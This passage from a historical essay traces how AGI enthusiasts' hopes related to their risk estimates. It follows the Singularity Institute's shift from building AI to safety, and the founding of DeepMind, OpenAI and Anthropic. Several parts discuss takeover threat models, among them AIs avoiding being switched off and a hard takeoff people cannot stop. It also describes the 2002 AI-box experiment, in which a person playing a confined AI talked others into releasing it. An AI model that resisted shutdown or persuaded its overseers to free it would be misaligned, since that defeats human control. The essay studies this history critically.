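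An older survey also suggests that hope doesn't simply lower people's estimates of danger. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled four groups, including people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford. Compared with a group of the most-cited AI researchers, the conference-goers thought an extremely good outcome from human-level AI was more likely, but they also thought an existential catastrophe was much more likely. This isn't a clean test, because one of the Oxford meetings was about the risks of AGI and would have attracted people who were already worried.

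Researchers can also rate the danger high and continue their work. Field cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which about 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The respondents had published papers at a major AI conference, and most were presumably still doing ordinary AI research. Their answers don't show whether they thought their own work added to the risk.

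Field thinks concern is low because many researchers have never learned the arguments. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who worry about AI are more likely to read the papers that use these terms, just as people with a certain outlook were more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

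Field also had each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Respondents' views barely changed whichever text they read. This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern, though a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

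### Which comes first

Enthusiasm and low estimates of danger could be linked in three ways. Hope might lower the estimate, or people who already think the danger is small might be more willing to join. A third factor, such as a general trust in technology, might also produce both the enthusiasm and the low estimate.

Career choice alone can make AGI builders more hopeful and less worried than other programmers, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 programmers are deciding whether to work on AGI, and half of them have high hopes for it. In each half, 50 people put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and 50 put it at 40%, so hope has no effect on the estimates. Now suppose that only the hopeful people with low estimates take the job. In a survey, all 50 builders would be hopeful and their average estimate would be 5%, compared with about 28% among the other 150 programmers. It would look as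 if hope had lowered the builders' estimates, although nobody's estimate had changed.

Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning people before they choose jobs. They might ask several thousand computer-science students what they hope for from AGI and how dangerous they think it is, then repeat the questions every year. If the unworried students went into capability work and their estimates stayed the same, job choice would explain the pattern. If hopeful and unhopeful students started with the same estimate and the hopeful ones lowered theirs over time, that would be better evidence that hope distorts judgement, though something else about them, such as the friends they made, could still be responsible.

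An experiment could deal with that problem. Researchers could randomly give some AI researchers a text about cured diseases and longer lives and others a neutral one, then ask both groups about the risks. Field tested whether warnings raise concern, but none of the four texts in the survey praised AGI, so it did not test whether hope lowers concern. The experiment would need to be much larger, with about 400 people in each group, to have a good chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation). If one in ten replied, as in Field's survey, that would mean sending about 8,000 invitations.

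Testing the effect of loyalty would be harder, because researchers can't assign people a group to be loyal to. But some fellowships and internships have more good applicants than places. If an AI company chose among equally qualified applicants by lottery, researchers could compare the winners' and losers' views of the danger a few years later. Any difference would show how working there had affected the winners' views, but not whether the cause was loyalty, salary or what they had learned on the job.

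It is too late to run any of these studies on the Extropians. As the closest substitute, a historian could use their email archive to compare what each member wrote about AI before and after starting to work on it. But many members never gave a numerical estimate of the danger, and those who changed their minds may have stopped posting.

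## The Singularity Institute's change from building AI to making it safe

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence. Its records show how its view of the danger changed over the next quarter of a century. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

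American charities state their main purpose on their annual tax returns. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes four versions from the institute's returns:

| Tax years | Stated purpose | What it meant for the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Build the AI, with safety as part of the design |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a research community | Still build it, but also support other people's work on AGI and its safety |
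| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and to improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology | Work out the theory of a safe AI first |
| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Do research, raise awareness and advise others, and build an AI only "as necessary" |

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. The word "Friendly" may make the founders look more careful than they were in July 2000. Charities file their returns after the year ends, so the wording could date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing *Creating Friendly AI*. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society" before the last change appeared on the tax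 returns. The formal change took eleven years going by the plan, or thirteen going by the returns.

### Safety as a tenth of the work

By June 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, he accepted that a badly designed AI could kill everyone. He cited Bostrom's list of eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, on which badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. But he expected safety to be a small part of the job. He predicted that even a rushed project would need at least ten times as many programmer-hours for the rest of the AI as for making it friendly.

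He still hoped for a utopia. He imagined that a friendly AI would offer every living person a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an uploaded mind with an equal share of the solar system.

Yudkowsky also argued that building AI sooner would be safer. Faster computers make AI easier to build, because a programmer can make up for poor understanding by having the machine try more possibilities, but they help much less with making its goals good. While computers were slow, only exceptional researchers would be able to build an AI, and he hoped they would also understand the danger. With enough computing power, any good programmer might build one, or it might even happen by accident. So he wanted a friendly AI to arrive soon after AI first became possible.

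Building an AI and giving it safe goals are different skills, so people clever enough to do the first may not be good at the second. Yudkowsky was a clever researcher, but he spent several years planning a superintelligence before he worked on how to give it safe goals.

He rejected a ban on AI because he thought that some country or group would ignore it. If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he argued, it could more easily end world hunger. He feared that frightened people would reject a plan with a 20% risk in favor of one with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, which is a total risk of about 86%. He also opposed regulation, because officials could check only whether a design looked right and would probably insist on impressive-sounding rules that did not work.

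Goertzel, who was then building an AI at the company Webmind, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Five weeks after publishing it, the institute formally began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build its AI.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays in 2008. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that he first took up Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case there was no moral truth for a superintelligence to discover. This let him change his mind gradually. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each time adjust his reasons but keep his plan to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

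In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky says he got the idea that broke this pattern from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces intricate animals without foresight. The story added a third case, an imaginary physical effect that brings about a chosen outcome by fixing the events that lead to it, with no mind involved. He realised that all three steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and called anything that does this an optimisation process.

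Words like "goal" had let Yudkowsky picture the AI as a kind of person, who might think about its goals and see that they were foolish. According to the orthogonality thesis, an optimisation process need not do this. When he looked at his 1997 design as an optimisation process, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. The AI was supposed to find out what was truly worth doing, and to prepare for that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. If it never found out, it would presumably have kept making more of them.

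In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in late 2002 he understood that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." He gives two main reasons for not doing so earlier. The first was that people in the field respected researchers who had code, or who at least said they could start writing it once they had funding, while anyone who admitted to not being ready immediately lost status. He had absorbed this attitude himself. The second was his old feeling that nothing could really destroy the future. He writes that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" when he saw that well-meaning people following the best available plan could still get everyone killed.

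The second reason supports the claim that utopian hopes made people see less danger. The first has little to do with utopia, since a programmer with no interest in immortality or space could also dislike admitting ignorance to colleagues.

Yudkowsky says he isn't sure of the order of these events, or even the year. One reader placed most of the change about a year earlier and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Records from the time suggest that the two were dating different things. In March 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer in an experiment and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He succeeded, and did so again with someone else in July, much as Vinge's story of the prisoner would suggest. So he was already taking the danger seriously well before late 2002, when he changed his plan.

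There is less evidence for the change of plan. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, which fits Yudkowsky's account, although software projects often fail for ordinary reasons. But a reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found a message from 9 December 2002 in which he still explained why the institute worked on AI instead of on making people smarter. He wrote that research on human enhancement would need at least $100 million a year, and that computers kept getting faster in the meantime. In April 2003 he told the SL4 list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. Apparently he no longer planned to start soon but still meant to build the AI.

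Yudkowsky's new thinking is clear in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which already describes the AI as an optimisation process. It proposes that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that. This is very different from building a machine to discover the purpose of life and trusting whatever it finds.

### The institute goes on funding AGI

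The institute changed more slowly than Yudkowsky did. Tyler Emerson became its executive director in March 2004 and moved it from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area the next year. Between December 2005 and February 2006, Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and other donors gave enough to claim the full match. Thiel joined the institute's advisers and remained an important funder until 2015. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. By 2011 the conference drew about 1,000 people a year and was starting to make a profit, and it had become a place for enthusiasts to meet investors.

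Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007. The next year the institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI from software that Novamente had written. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns to work on it. Yudkowsky's organisation was now helping other people write AGI code, more than five years after he had decided that he wasn't ready to write it himself.

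Support for OpenCog shrank after Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over, and Goertzel gave up his title in 2010. He recalls in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which the think tank IEET republished, that he never directed any of the institute's research except OpenCog. The institute had included both AI builders and safety theorists, and the balance between them shifted when the leadership changed.

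Poor management may also explain some of the institute's delay in updating the mission statement on its tax return. In 2009 the institute discovered that two people who had worked for it had stolen about $118,000, more than Thiel had given in the matching drive.

### Goertzel's objection

Most of Goertzel's essay is a reply to the institute's followers, some of whom had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. One had compared building an AGI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

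Goertzel could not find a clear statement of the argument, so he put one together from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could easily drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff" that people have little hope of stopping.
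4. A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless the AI began with a provably friendly design.

He found the first claim plausible but did not accept the others. Human values have changed a great deal over history, and he thought they were fairly robust. He expected AI to reach the level of a highly intelligent person gradually, before any hard takeoff, which would give researchers time to learn. He saw no way to estimate how a takeoff would end, and objected that showing something is possible does not show that it is likely.

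He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a real computer depends on assumptions about physics that physicists may revise. Nobody knows how to define "safe" or "friendly" precisely enough to prove that a machine will be either. He suspected that any AI efficient enough to run on real computers would be partly unpredictable. His sketch of a provably safe AI, called GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to be practical.

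Goertzel was right that the institute's followers had not shown that disaster was very probable, but safety work can be justified without showing that. Someone who gives a hard takeoff an even chance, and a bad outcome an even chance if it happens, puts the danger at one in four, which would justify a great deal of safety work before anyone builds the AI. Goertzel's doubts that an AI could be proven safe have held up better, since AI companies now run very large systems that nobody has been able to prove safe.

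Goertzel's alternative was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. AI companies have roughly followed the first part of this plan, though their early systems were chatbots. The second part assumes that people could agree to pause, but Goertzel wrote in the same essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

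The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up the dispute in a written exchange with Goertzel that began in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser summarized the views they shared. Both thought that the right technology could prevent involuntary death, that people could improve themselves by merging with machines, and that AGI would probably arrive this century. Both also thought that AGI might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it.

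Goertzel suggested that some goals are stupid. He felt that an AI that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by Goertzel's own standards, and that an AI could pursue it intelligently. Muehlhauser was right, for the same reason that a paperclip machine would not give up paperclips. But his answer shows only that an AI could have a terrible goal. It doesn't address what Goertzel had asked, which was how likely people are to build such an AI by accident and how much warning they would get.

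The exchange is good evidence against a simple version of the claim that techno-utopian motives steered people toward building AGI rather than securing it. The two men shared most of the transhumanist hopes, yet one was trying to build AGI and the other to make it safe. They disagreed about how great the danger was. They also disagreed, as Legg and Yudkowsky had in 2008, about how much theory could achieve before anyone had a working design.

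### From mathematics to a halt

In its August 2011 plan, the institute still hoped that AI with the right goals could bring "unprecedented well-being to Earth and beyond", but the plan's first strategy was to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser became director that November. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company. The institute took its present name the next month, and in April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and focus on mathematics.

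One of the problems concerned an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose it switches on a new version only after proving that the new version will act safely. If the new version also acts on what it can prove, the old one has to establish that what the new one proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of mathematics cannot prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. The AI could then approve only a new version that reasons with a weaker system, and after enough rewrites it might be able to prove very little. The institute's researchers looked for ways around this, and also studied how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them.

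According to Timelines, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. It gave $3.75 million the next year, partly because an outside expert had praised the work on probabilities. But in December 2020 the institute reported slow progress on research directions it had begun in 2017, and felt it needed to change course. The team working on the mathematical foundations left in June 2024 to continue independently.

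The institute eventually turned to politics, although Yudkowsky had long doubted that politics could help. In about 2016 he told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long. He said that if he ruled the world, he would gather researchers on an island, where they could work without publishing results that helped others build AI sooner. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies, though he said he did not expect it to happen. In May 2024 the institute adopted the aim of persuading the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI.

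Yudkowsky could come to support a ban without thinking any better of governments. In 2001 he believed that a careful project could succeed and that a ban would only give careless projects the lead. Once he expected every project to fail, it no longer mattered which was ahead, and a ban with a small chance of working was better than nothing.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November the institute's policy researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. In 2026 the institute still opposed building one, but "premature" leaves room to build one later. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that people might make themselves smarter first. Yudkowsky rejected that route in 1999, partly because it would take too long.

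### What it cost to change

The institute kept its hope of a far better future while reversing its view of how to reach it, so the hope did not determine the direction of its work. But changing direction was easier for the institute than for most organisations. It had no working AI, no customers and no investors expecting a return, and the project it gave up existed mostly on paper. Thiel kept funding it after it moved to mathematics. A company that stopped building AGI would lose its main product and probably most of its staff.

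Yudkowsky was slow to act on good arguments. Bostrom and Billy Brown had given him the main objections to his plan in December 1998, about four years before he decided to abandon it. Hope may have caused some of the delay, along with pride and youth, since he was 19 when he first heard the objections.

The institute is an unusual case, and it attracts attention partly because it changed its goal. Goertzel had much the same hopes and heard the same warnings for years, but kept building AGI.

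## How enthusiast networks supplied founders, staff and money to AI companies

DeepMind, the first large company created to build AGI, came partly out of Goertzel's circle. Its co-founder Shane Legg worked at Webmind and then wrote a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, at University College London, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman.

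People who arrived later often started with Yudkowsky's writing. He launched the website LessWrong in 2009, and the Singularity Institute called it "a key venue" for recruitment. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. According to Timelines, several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

During a panel at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the moderator asked Thiel and Yudkowsky when they had realised they wanted to change the world. Thiel answered that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", The New Atlantis reports. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him not to. But they had different dangers in mind. In a talk at the summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up,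 according to 1843 (2019).

### Legg's argument with Yudkowsky

Legg had already given his reasons for building AGI without waiting for safety research to finish. On 30 September 2008 Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, about his decision to stop and admit that he wasn't ready to build an AI, and Legg replied in the comments. Legg understood Yudkowsky to want to solve Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. He thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so he thought anyone who solved safety first was unlikely to build one first.

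Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added to a finished design. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," he wrote. He had worked out a handful of basic problems and noticed that AGI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought that people who kept watching their rivals would never see what the problem required of them, and that those requirements held even if meeting them took more time than they had.

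Legg said this did not change his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was small and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so somebody else would probably build AGI first and the group's work would make no difference. Most of the AI researchers he had asked thought that worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He aimed to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible.

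Legg argued persuasively that an incomplete solution can be worth having. If people would otherwise almost certainly die, a design that gives them a one-in-five chance of survival is a great improvement. But he needed some reason to think that his own design would be better than the alternative. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, argued that nobody gains by building AGI sooner unless they know their plan can lead to a good outcome. Nesov agreed that if doom were otherwise 99.9% likely, people should use a plan with even a 1% chance of success.

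The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, suggested as a compromise that a careful group keep researching safety until the last moment at which it could still beat its competitors. This is sensible advice if the group can see how far its competitors have got, but otherwise it has to guess, and if it is afraid of losing, it will stop the safety research too early. Carl Shulman, who later worked for the Singularity Institute, wrote that the argument for beating a more reckless rival "is not wrong", but that it misleads people who apply it in a biased way. Yudkowsky had described such a bias in his post. He thought AGI researchers could easily imagine a headline about someone else's success, but found it much harder to imagine that their own mistake might kill six billion people.

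In 2009 Legg proposed on his blog that a parent organisation should back several promising AGI teams and drop the ones that made no progress. He thought the Singularity Institute was relying entirely on one heavily constrained project. In 2011, while running DeepMind's research, he said in a LessWrong interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". So Legg, who shared Goertzel's hopes for AGI, was building it even though he did not think it was safe.

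### The money for DeepMind

According to the magazine 1843, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel. His lecture there in August 2010 was a pretext for meeting him. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, gives a similar account. When they met, Hassabis talked about chess, which Thiel also played, rather than his company. Thiel invited him and Legg back to pitch the company, and Thiel's firm later invested about £1.4 million.

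Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had wanted to build intelligent machines since his youth. The enthusiasts' network gave him a co-founder and an investor, but not his ambition. It probably also gave Legg some of his ambition.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invested in AI startups out of fear. He was a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a restaurant in San Francisco's airport in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), he said that the Singularity Institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He told Semafor that his philosophy as an investor had been "to displace money that doesn't care".

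Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also sat on its board. Replacing a careless investor makes a difference only if the new one uses the shares differently, and a 1% stake carries very few votes. A board seat offers a better chance to persuade people. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made it promise to set up an ethics board, but Google never named the members.

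### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of a biography of Hassabis, Musk tried to buy the company before Google did, but Hassabis turned him down, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk then helped start a competitor.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in 2026. The dispute has made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through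 a non-profit, and promised to support regulation.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, and safety was to be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. In February Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had thanked Dario Amodei for help with the draft. In its public announcement that December, OpenAI said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI might benefit society, and just as hard to imagine how much it might damage society if someone built or used it wrongly.

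Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, its founders had to decide what "open" meant. In early January 2016 they discussed an essay by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had commented on Legg's argument with Yudkowsky. Alexander warned that publishing everything could help a careless group build a dangerous AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

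In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He said that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, and that it would be a bad idea to give Musk enough control to do the same.

The emails are better evidence than later interviews, but Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man known to fear both AI and Google, so he had good reason to stress the dangers. Each side in the lawsuit has also publicised the messages that help its case. The legal question was whether OpenAI's leaders broke promises to run it as a charity, so the result cannot show whether they were right to build AGI. Altman's blog post is useful evidence of what they believed because he published it three months before he approached Musk with the plan.

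### Anthropic and the third attempt

Amodei joined Tallinn and GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, on a phone call about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. The call opened a conversation that GiveWell published in 2011. Ten years later, Amodei was starting Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues from OpenAI, and Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety.

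Tallinn had doubts even then. He thought a company focused on safety was great, but he also said "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster. He didn't take a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of the Singularity Institute. By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He said Anthropic was far more careful than the other laboratories he had seen, but it was dealing with dangerous things and he wasn't sure anyone should be.

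Anthropic explained its reasoning in a March 2023 statement on safety, saying that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably, that AI might soon progress very fast, and that researchers needed to work on the most advanced models to study their dangers. In a pitch to investors that leaked the following month, Anthropic put more weight on winning, predicting that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

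The biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety, that OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's wanted to be safer than OpenAI. "It was like a competitive safety thing," he said. A New York Times history similarly concluded that the people most afraid of AI had decided to build it themselves, according to Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*.

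### When careful people should go first

Legg, Altman and Anthropic's founders all used versions of one argument. Someone will build AGI, so it is better for careful people to build it first. The argument has at least five premises:

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Somebody will build AGI soon whatever the careful group does | Governments stop it, or the others lack the money or skill unless the group shows them how |
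| The group's AI would be safer than its rivals' | Nobody knows how to make AGI safe, or competition wears away the group's precautions |
| The group can finish first, or change what the others do | Richer rivals overtake it and ignore its example |
| Joining the race does not speed it up much | The group's discoveries, products and fundraising make the others hurry |
| The group's people and money could not do more good elsewhere | Outside research or campaigning would reduce the danger more |

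A simple formula shows how four of these premises work together. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if a rival finishes first and r the risk if the careful group does. Let w be the group's chance of finishing first, and s the extra risk that its entry adds to every project by making the race faster. If somebody is certain to build AGI, entering the race makes humanity safer only if

w × (R − r) > s

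Suppose that R is 30%, r is 10% and w is one in four. Entering then lowers the total risk from 30% to 25%. But if the added competition makes every project six percentage points more dangerous, the total rises to 31%, and the group should stay out.

The result is just as sensitive to the first premise. If there is a one-in-five chance that nobody will build AGI unless the careful group joins, staying out carries a risk of only 24%. Joining is then slightly worse than staying out, even if it doesn't make anyone else hurry.

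The history of large language models is the best test of the premises about speed and inevitability. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. Amodei helped lead the work at OpenAI that produced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In January 2020 he and several other future co-founders of Anthropic published a paper showing that such models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Critics say that no other company was ready to train models on that scale, and that the people who feared a race therefore started one several years early.

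But others were already moving in the same direction. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, three months before OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have brought the technology forward by a decade. A year or two is more plausible, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 certainly made Google hurry.

Defenders add that progress may be safer if it comes early. If people put off building large models while chips keep improving, someone could later make a sudden leap by using all the spare hardware. Early models also give researchers something to study. But early progress helps only if people use the extra warning, and companies that buy more chips to stay ahead also help pay for the next generation of hardware.

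The third premise has some support, since a company can influence its rivals without beating them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied developing more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. Critics replied that the companies could change these rules whenever they liked. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It had good reason to doubt that a pause would stop anyone else, but that was also true when it made the commitment.

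Each company that accepts the argument for building AGI first makes it look stronger to the next. Altman pointed to Google, which had become a threat partly by buying the company Legg had founded to make the first AGI safer. Anthropic's founders could then point to both Google and OpenAI. Each group was right that somebody else was building AGI, partly because earlier careful people had decided to go first.

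### What safety concerns did for recruitment

Concern about safety brought some talented people into capability work, and the clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues published a way to teach a program a goal that nobody could easily write down. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair, and the program learned to predict those choices and then to act on them. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano saw the method as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, a product that follows instructions.

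The same work therefore contributed to both safety and capability. Christiano has argued that companies would soon have found something similar, and that it was worth learning early how the method fails. Both points are fair, but the technique still helped sales.

Concern for safety also helps companies hire. According to a commentary reproduced on the writer Molly White's page *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, Anthropic offers researchers "the creation of a machine god" and a reputation for caring about the dangers. The commentary is hostile, but it describes a real attraction. One early employee has written that joining in 2021 seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and that they had listed in advance the events that would make them quit.

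Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic were building had at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone. He joined because he thought he could do more good inside the company. His job is safety work by most definitions, but it also makes Claude a better product.

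Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, helped move people and money into AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, got a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

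Open Philanthropy said it made the grant mainly to gain influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Critics thought the grant improved the reputation of a company advancing AI capabilities among people who feared AI. The money mattered less, since Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. The influence also turned out to be weak. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, two of the four directors who voted for it had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

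80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has long recommended some jobs at the leading AI companies. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, asked it to stop listing jobs at OpenAI, arguing that the company had shown it could not be trusted. The charity kept listing safety and security roles because it believed someone has to do that work where the most advanced models are, but it warned applicants to consider the objections. It is hard to decide which roles belong on the list, because training a chatbot to follow its instructions more reliably may make it safer, easier to sell, or both.

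Supporters of this advice argue that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on capabilities, the companies will hire people who fear it less, and progress will slow only a little. That seems right when equally good applicants are plentiful. The argument is less convincing for an exceptional researcher like Amodei, because the companies could not easily have replaced him, and his decision to join may have changed how fast the field moved.

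### How many people do each kind of work

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, estimated that about 600 people were doing technical AI safety research full time in 2025 and another 500 were in related work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. For both years, he listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people at each were working on safety. The totals are rough because companies don't publish the size of their safety teams and many academics work on safety part of the time.

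Counts of capability researchers are rougher still. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards joined OpenAI's safety staff, put the number at perhaps 100,000, partly because a single machine-learning conference had drawn about 30,000 people. That is about 170 times McAleese's 600. But most of those people were working on things like image recognition or film recommendations, and few were trying to build AGI. Counting only the people who train the most advanced models would give a much smaller ratio.

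In a 2026 interview, Tallinn told the physicist Hsu that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training and less than $1 billion on safety, though he added that such spending is hard to count. The larger figure includes data centres and their electricity, which also serve ordinary customers, so it overstates what companies spend on making AI more capable.

These figures show how the whole field divides its effort, but most people in the field never read an Extropian essay, so the figures don't directly test the steering claim. A better test would count how many of the people who wrote for the Extropians list, SL4 and early LessWrong went into each kind of work. The count might well show more of them in safety, since the Singularity Institute and many later safety groups recruited from those places.

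### People who took the other route

Some of the people who built the first large language models later left to work on safety elsewhere. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, started a team at his centre to test models for dangerous abilities. That team became METR, an independent evaluator. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the British government's AI safety institute.

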